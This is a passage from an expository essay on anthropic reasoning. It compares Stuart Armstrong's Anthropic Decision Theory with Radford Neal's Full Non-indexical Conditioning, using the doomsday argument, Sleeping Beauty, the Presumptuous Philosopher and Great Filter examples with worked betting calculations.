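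His next attempt used a decision about saving. Each generation can consume a resource or leave it to the next, to whom it will be worth r times as much. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of lasting another generation, which would raise the number of people who have ever lived by a fifth. A total utilitarian leaves the resource if r is above 1/0.8 = 1.25. An average utilitarian must also divide by the larger population, so she leaves it only if r is above 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. She acts as though she were more afraid of the future than the total utilitarian, but average utilitarianism explains this without ADT. Linking her decisions with those of other generations could make the effect larger or smaller. Armstrong concluded that ADT contained no real doomsday argument.

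In September 2017 Armstrong returned to the problem and found the behaviour he had been looking for. The revised ADT paper uses two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, which has probability p. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event, also with probability p, occurs. Let Ω be the number of people who will ever live if humanity survives, and ω the smaller number if it doesn't.

A total utilitarian doesn't mind which coupon she gets. An average utilitarian divides the £1 by everyone who ever lives, so the survival coupon is worth p/Ω to her. The other coupon can pay out in either future and is worth

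p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

This is always more, because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. With p = 0.5, Ω = 10¹⁴ and ω = 10¹¹, the survival coupon is worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the other is worth about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², roughly 500 times as much.

What would an onlooker who took her for a total utilitarian think she believed? Armstrong (2017), in *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, works this out by comparing each coupon with a certain £1, which is worth (1 − p)/ω + p/Ω to her. The value of the survival coupon divided by the value of the certain pound gives her apparent probability of survival:

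p′ = (p/Ω) ÷ [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω].

With the same numbers,

p′ = (0.5/10¹⁴) ÷ (0.5/10¹¹ + 0.5/10¹⁴) = 1/1001 ≈ 0.001.

This is the SSA answer. For the unrelated event, the same division gives p, or 0.5. The doomsday argument likewise does not change the probabilities of unrelated events.

The two formulas agree because both divide by the number of people, but they do so for different reasons. In the doomsday argument, 1/n is the chance that a random human has your birth rank. In Armstrong's method, it is the effect of one pound on an average over n people, which doesn't depend on birth rank. An alien who cared about average human welfare would value the coupons the same way, even though it has no human birth rank.

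In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong (2018) recasts the bet as a choice between consuming something now and consuming it in twenty years, with an even chance that a disaster ends humanity before then. An ordinary selfish person would wait if the later benefit were more than twice as large. With the populations above, an average utilitarian would wait only if it were more than 1001 times as large.

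In the 2017 discussion, Armstrong says that a consistent average utilitarian should behave as if doom were near, but a total utilitarian should not. For the average utilitarian, this applies only to rewards that depend on survival. Whether an average utilitarian should try to prevent extinction is a separate question, which depends mainly on whether future people would raise average utility.

### Whom to average over

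An average utilitarian has to decide whose welfare goes into the average, and this brings the reference class back. Suppose Beauty also cares about k people outside the experiment. After tails, the two purchases raise the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + k). After heads, the single purchase lowers it by x/(1 + k). Setting the expected change to zero gives her highest price:

x = 2(1 + k) ÷ (4 + 3k).

This is £1/2 when k is 0, £3/5 when k is 2 and about £0.665 when k is 100, and it approaches £2/3 as k grows. The amount in pounds equals the probability of tails under SSA with k outsiders in the reference class. For example, that probability was 3/5 when the outsiders were the Prince's two awakenings.

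The doomsday bet is just as sensitive to who you include in the average. If you average only over people alive today, their number is the same in both futures, and your apparent probability of survival returns to 0.5. If you instead add 10¹⁶ other animals to both totals, the probability is about 0.498.

ADT therefore still requires a choice of class, but moves it from beliefs to values, where it is less objectionable. Neal objected to letting a judgement about who counts change a factual forecast. In Armstrong's theory, that judgement changes only what you want, and people who care about different populations can be expected to make different bets.

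ADT also has another class, made up of everyone whose decision is linked with yours. Armstrong accepts this class and considers it natural, because how people reason determines who is in it, and someone can be in it for one decision and outside it for the next. He contrasts it with a class that one reader had proposed, everyone who thinks about the doomsday argument. It is unclear how much thought would qualify someone for that class, or whether their conclusion would matter.

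### Betting and believing

In this version, Adam and Eve are average utilitarians who want sex but not a pregnancy. Their pleasure counts towards an average over two people if Eve doesn't conceive, while the burden of a pregnancy counts towards an average over billions if she does. So they go ahead almost as though conception were impossible, even though they believe it has a probability of 1/2. In the 2018 discussion, one reader observed that a couple who relied on SSA would do the same thing but explain it differently.

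Another reader used this difference to object that the doomsday argument is about what to believe after taking your birth rank into account, and doesn't involve anyone's preference for average or total welfare. So we can explain why someone might bet on doom without learning whether to expect it.

Armstrong replies that self-locating probabilities don't mean anything until you say what they are for. An ordinary probability expresses what you expect to see, and you can make that precise by penalising wrong forecasts. But if you have copies, you also have to say whose penalties count. Suppose Beauty forecasts tails with probability q on each awakening, and her penalty is the square of her error. Adding up the penalties gives an expected total of ½q² + ½ × 2(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 2/3. Averaging them within each world gives ½q² + ½(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1/2. Adding produces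 SIA and averaging produces SSA, so for Armstrong the dispute comes down to how much you care about your copies' penalties.

Philosophers have not generally accepted this. Armstrong submitted the ADT paper to seven philosophy journals without success, and he recalls that reviewers either thought it wasn't important enough or were committed to probabilities. Philosophers still argue over Beauty's credence, and most of the published positions are thirder. Ackermans reports that Schwarz defended the Lewisian halfer in 2025 with a rule that maximises *average* expected accuracy, but objects that the rule has very counterintuitive consequences. Both treat the choice of an average as a question about rational belief, with better and worse answers, and Armstrong's calculation doesn't prove them wrong.

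It is also unclear how far his reply carries over from Beauty to the doomsday argument. Beauty can't tell which awakening she is in, but you know you are about the 60 billionth human, and nobody born in the year 5000 shares your evidence. When a reader of the 2017 post raised this point, Armstrong answered that if SSA's defenders may reason as if they hadn't yet learned their rank, he may choose a policy the same way.

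Armstrong's scoring test gives him a better answer. You make one forecast of humanity's survival, with no copies to share the penalty, and your expected squared error is lowest if you say 0.5. Saying 0.001 would be best only if you divided your error by the number of humans who ever live, which is a strange way to judge a forecast because nearly all of them had no part in it.

A defender of the doomsday argument will object that this calculation starts from a survival probability of 0.5 and does not update it on your birth rank. Whether your rank should change that probability is the point in dispute. Armstrong can fairly reply that SSA and SIA need the same starting probabilities before adjusting them. But ADT keeps those probabilities fixed when you learn your rank, so using it does commit you to a view on how likely survival is.

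## Where the two methods disagree and what each costs

In the doomsday example, FNC and ADT both leave the probability of a long future at 0.5. They differ when the theories being compared imply different numbers of people who could have had your memories, or who actually have them.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA, the Presumptuous Philosopher, works just as well against FNC. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten intelligent species, the other about ten trillion. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. If they run the experiment anyway and it favours the first theory, the philosopher will conclude that the experiment went wrong, since experiments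 do so far more often than once in a trillion times.

FNC seems to support the philosopher, because ten trillion species provide a trillion times as many chances for someone with your memories to exist. Neal replies that it matters whether the second theory has more species because they are more densely packed or because the universe is bigger.

Marochnik's 1983 theory of planet formation allows Earth-like planets only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where the stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose a tenth of the galaxy lies in this zone, and you consider the theory as likely as a rival on which such planets form everywhere. Earth-like planets are a tenth as common on Marochnik's theory, which gives you a tenth as many chances to exist, so FNC lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/11. If astronomers then discover that the sun is in the zone, the probability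 returns to 1/2, because this was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a probability of 1/10 on the rival. Under SSA, with all intelligent observers in the reference class, the probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 10/11 after the discovery.

Neal tests these answers by again imagining companions, this time a dozen intelligent plasma beings in the atmosphere of every star. Both theories predict the same number of them, and we get to know the ones in our sun. They lower the probability of Marochnik's theory to 1/11 when they learn that their star has an inhabited planet, because as far as they know the sun could be anywhere in the galaxy. After learning that the sun is in the zone, they return to 1/2. That seems right. If you find a certain fish in an acidic lake, you learn nothing about whether it also lives in other lakes.

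A defender of SSA can make the star-beings agree with us on 10/11 by putting everyone in one reference class. But then the star-beings must favour Marochnik's theory from the start, merely because it implies that planet-dwellers outnumber them by less. If each star had trillions of star-beings instead of a dozen, the final answer under SSA would be 1/2. The number of star-beings has no obvious bearing on a theory about planets, so this case favours FNC.

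The problem is harder when the two theories differ in the size of the universe but not in the density of observers. Suppose one theory implies 10²⁴ galaxies and the other 10¹². FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Considering the star-beings doesn't avoid this result, because they too are more likely to exist in the larger universe and would reach the same extreme conclusion.

In reply, Neal questions whether the two theories were equally likely to begin with. A guess about where eels spawn can draw on knowledge of other fish and ocean currents, and ultimately on instincts shaped by evolution, but nothing comparable tells you whether space is more likely to have the topology of a torus or a sphere. Olum has suggested making the prior probability of a universe inversely proportional to its size, which would exactly cancel FNC's preference for the larger universe. Neal finds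 this contrived, but no more arbitrary than equal priors. Supporters of the smaller universe could also remove its disadvantage by adding a trillion more universes like it to their theory, though this would be inelegant. Neal concludes that the case doesn't clearly count against FNC.

This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have refuted FNC, but it doesn't make the trillion-to-one preference any easier to believe, and anyone who applies FNC with equal priors must still accept it.

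Believers in the doomsday argument are in a weak position to object, though. Lacki (2021) points out in *The Noonday Argument* that they are presumptuous in the opposite direction, since they too become extremely certain about distant places without looking at them. If colonists might settle 10¹⁰ stars with 10¹⁰ people around each, SSA puts the odds against this at about a billion to one. Lacki adds that if astronomers did discover a galaxy-spanning society, this reasoning would force us to suspect them of faking the data.

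Armstrong turns the philosopher's claim into a bet. The small universe contains a trillion observers, one of whom is the philosopher. The large one contains 10²⁴ times as many, including 10²⁴ copies of the philosopher. A philosopher who is a total utilitarian can sensibly risk up to £10²⁴ to win £1 on the large universe, because all 10²⁴ copies there will make the same bet and each will win £1. This is no stranger than other cases in which a huge number of small gains outweighs one enormous loss. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher ignores the copies' winnings and bets at even odds, like a believer in SSA.

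But that depends on the kind of selfishness, as it did for Beauty. Suppose the philosopher in the small universe is equally likely to be any of the 10²⁴. A philosopher who cares only about one particular body then wins with probability 1/2 and loses with probability 1/2 × 10⁻²⁴, because in most small universes that body doesn't exist. This philosopher accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian, and only someone who cares about whoever has the philosopher's mind should accept even odds.

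### When someone else has your memories

Under FNC, you can learn from evidence only if a person with exactly your memories is unlikely to exist. This condition holds in a universe of ordinary size, even though many observers there are badly misled. Suppose an instrument gives a wrong reading once in a billion readings. With more than a billion inhabited planets, such an instrument has probably misled someone. But the chance that someone has *all* your memories, including the reading, is still about a billion times greater if the reading is correct. You can therefore trust the reading without treating yourself as a randomly chosen observer.

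This fails if the universe is so large that duplicates of you are likely. Neal estimates the size required by supposing that each of your 10¹¹ neurons stores one bit, which allows about 10^(3 × 10¹⁰) different sets of memories. If every star in the observable universe had an inhabited planet, with 10¹⁰ people in each of 10¹⁰ generations, there would be about 10⁴² observers. For duplicates to be likely, the universe would have to be around 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe.

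Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite. Theories in which the early universe expanded rapidly ("inflation") generally imply that every possible observer exists infinitely many times. Someone with your memories then exists whatever else is true, so FNC can't use those memories to test anything. Neal admits this but proposes to ignore infinity for now, because it may disappear from later theories and because it would be surprising if regions that have never affected us were crucial to reasoning about local matters. Even an immortal who waited for news from such regions would need more and more memory to hold it, which would make duplicates rarer again.

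An infinite universe is harder to ignore under FNC. If you give it one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ and are otherwise sure that nothing exists beyond what we can observe, FNC multiplies the odds on infinity by about 10^29,999,999,958, and you become practically certain of it. You can avoid this only by giving infinity a prior probability that is zero or practically zero, and nothing we know about cosmology justifies that.

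In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki also condition on all of our data and reject the idea that anything selected us at random. They accept that our data therefore can't distinguish between two models if both are certain to contain those data at least once. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they add an assumption about which of the copies we are likely to be, and test it together with the theory.

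This matters most for Boltzmann brains, which are brains that random fluctuations assemble, complete with false memories. If a universe contains infinitely many of them and you assume that you are equally likely to be any copy of yourself, you are probably a Boltzmann brain and can't predict anything. Assuming instead that you are probably an ordinary observer lets you make predictions again. The physicist Sean Carroll observes in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that using all your data keeps you from drawing rash conclusions about life on other planets but doesn't help with Boltzmann brains, since vast numbers of them share your data.

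So FNC probably needs some indexical assumption in a universe this large. But an assumption about exact copies of you is much narrower than the doomsday argument's assumption, which covers people with quite different memories.

A reader of Armstrong's post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* suggests another repair, which keeps FNC's probabilities but combines them with a decision rule that chooses for all your identical copies at once. Suppose a trillion physicists with identical memories each use an instrument that errs once in a billion times to test whether theory A or theory B is true. Yours indicates A. About a trillion physicists will see this result if A is true, and about a thousand if B is true. Somebody was practically certain to see it either way, so FNC leaves the probability of A at 1/2. But if everyone who sees it bets on A, about a trillion people win if A is true and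 only about a thousand lose if B is true, so under this rule they should all accept odds of up to a billion to one.

ADT recommends the same bet to a total utilitarian, and also to an average utilitarian who averages over all the physicists. It therefore lets people act sensibly on evidence that FNC can't use. Combining FNC with ADT restores this recommendation, but you then stake a billion pounds to win one pound on a claim you give a probability of 1/2. It is then hard to say what the probability is for, which is Armstrong's complaint about self-locating probabilities in general.

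Armstrong claims that ADT also works with infinitely many observers, as long as utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. A total utilitarian might still struggle to choose between an option where infinitely many people each win a pound and one where they each win two, because both totals are infinite.

### A change of mind you can see coming

Armstrong's post *Anthropics*, the source of the earlier example in which copies of you watch random bits, uses that example as an objection to FNC. It doesn't require a huge universe. Suppose there is either one of you or 100 copies, with equal probability, and the copies never communicate. If you have seen k bits, the odds that there are 100 copies are

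[1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰] ÷ 2⁻ᵏ.

These odds are 1 to 1 before you see any bits, 2 to 1 after one bit, about 95 to 1 after ten and almost 100 to 1 after twenty. The odds rise this way whichever bits you see, so you know from the start that you will end up nearly certain that there are 100 copies. Normally, if you know that evidence will make you more confident of something, you should be more confident already. If everyone then forgets all but the last bit, the odds return to 2 to 1.

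The trouble is that "someone saw 0" and "someone saw 1" can both be true, and with 100 copies they almost certainly are. If an outsider asks whether anyone's first bit was 0, a "yes" favours 100 copies and a "no" practically rules them out, so the outsider can't predict which way the evidence will go. But you can predict that your evidence will favour 100 copies, because whichever bit you see, someone has seen it.

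SIA doesn't have this problem, as it gives 100 to 1 throughout. But *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes a similar problem for SIA. If a coin lands tails, someone duplicates you immediately, and if it lands heads, they wait a minute. SIA favours tails by two to one during that minute and then returns to even odds. A reader defends SIA by pointing out that you lose information when the minute is up, because you can no longer be sure that you aren't the new duplicate. This defence doesn't help FNC in the example with 100 copies, where everybody exists from the start and only gains memories.

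The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* describes a general consensus that standard Bayesian updating has to be amended or supplemented for beliefs about who, where or when you are. That consensus also doesn't help much here, because FNC is supposed to avoid such beliefs and apply ordinary updating to facts about the world.

A better defence is that real people never start with zero bits. Their experiences, like Beauty's on her two awakenings, will differ by far more than twenty bits before they can think about the puzzle, so FNC will give them odds of almost 100 to 1 from the beginning. Neal doubts that exactly identical experiences are possible even in principle, and warns against drawing conclusions from such extreme assumptions. The inconsistency is therefore harmless in practice, but it is still a flaw in a rule meant to be fundamental.

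In Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, a version of Sleeping Beauty, Beauty sees red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. The colour plays the same role as Rosenthal's dime. Whichever colour she sees, updating on the fact that she woke to it at some point lowers her probability of heads to 1/3, and she could have foreseen this change. A halfer replies that the colour is obviously irrelevant, so updating on that fact must be a mistake.

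ADT avoids the dispute. Suppose Beauty plans to buy the £1 coupon on tails only when she sees red. She then buys once if the coin lands tails, and with probability ½ if it lands heads. For a total utilitarian, buying at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she pays up to £2/3. An average utilitarian who counts the two awakenings as two people halves the gain after tails, so she pays up to £1/2. Both prices are the same as before, so seeing the colour doesn't change what either would pay.

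The inconsistency doesn't affect the doomsday calculation either. In Armstrong's example, the larger world contains more people who might see exactly what you see, whereas a longer human future adds people who remember other centuries. If you now toss a coin twenty times and remember the results, the probability that someone has your memories falls by a factor of about a million in both futures, so the odds between them stay the same.

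### Pessimism from an empty sky

FNC removes the doomsday argument but gives other reasons to worry, which arise from Neal's attempt to deal with another presumptuous conclusion. Suppose you calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets using Newton's theory of gravity, and a billion using Einstein's. After allowing for possible mistakes, you consider the two figures equally likely. FNC then favours the billion by a million to one, although you haven't checked either calculation.

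So far, however, every example has assumed that species in different star systems can't affect one another. In reality a species from elsewhere might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or made itself known to us, and then nobody would have your memories. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises if nobody interferes. The number of other species is proportional to p, because it depends on the same unknowns, such as how easily life begins. Let f measure how likely a species is to spread or make contact, and let V measure how much opportunity there has been for others to arise and reach us. The expected number of species that interfere is fpV. If they act independently, the probability that none does is exp(−fpV), so

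P(someone with your memories exists) = p exp(−fpV).

This is greatest when fpV = 1, so FNC favours more life only up to the point where one species, on average, would have interfered with us. Even then, there is a 37% chance that none would have, so it is unsurprising that we haven't met any. This cap also limits the presumption about planets, and the extra life that FNC does favour might come from more planets, from life starting more easily, or from intelligence evolving more often.

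Neal illustrates this with invented but plausible uncertainties. Take one factor in p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and one factor in f, such as the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. Your average estimate of each is 0.111 before you apply FNC. Afterwards it depends on V:

| V | Factor in p | Factor in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
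| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

At V = 10, the preference for multicellular life has vanished, but the chance of avoiding self-destruction has fallen by a fifth. Neal finds this disturbing because that chance applies to us too. Still, the drop is much smaller than in the doomsday argument, which cut the probability of a long future from 0.5 to 0.001. It also rests on the observation that we see no aliens. The exact figures depend on the invented uncertainties, and someone much less sure how often civilisations destroy themselves would have to become more pessimistic.

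Katja Grace has used SIA to argue that the Great Filter, whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that fill the galaxy, is probably still ahead of us. If the filter comes early, for example because life hardly ever begins, few civilisations reach our stage, whereas if it comes late, many reach our stage and then fail. Suppose an early filter would leave one civilisation like ours and a late filter a thousand, and you think the two are equally likely. SIA then favours the late filter by a thousand to one. FNC gives the same result, provided that each of the thousand could have produced someone with your memories. Neal's model supports a weaker version of the argument, since it also favours worlds in which life often gets as far as we have but then rarely spreads.

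Armstrong has translated Grace's argument into a bet. Suppose a late filter would destroy your civilisation with probability q, and you can pay C for complete protection. Survival is worth B. If you consider only your own civilisation, you should pay whenever C is less than qB/2, because there is an even chance that the filter is already behind you and the money is wasted. Now suppose you are a total utilitarian, and that your decision is linked with those of all the civilisations at your stage, of which there are M if the filter is late and only one if it is early. Paying is worth

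½M(qB − C) − ½C,

so you should pay whenever C is less than qB × M/(M + 1). When M is 1000, this is almost qB. An onlooker would think you were 99.9% sure that the filter lay ahead, although you still gave it a probability of 1/2.

The linked decisions can at most double what you are willing to pay, however many civilisations there are. If you cared about the average civilisation instead of the total, the most you would pay would stay at qB/2. Someone who follows FNC and accepts the same numbers actually expects the filter to lie ahead, whatever they care about.
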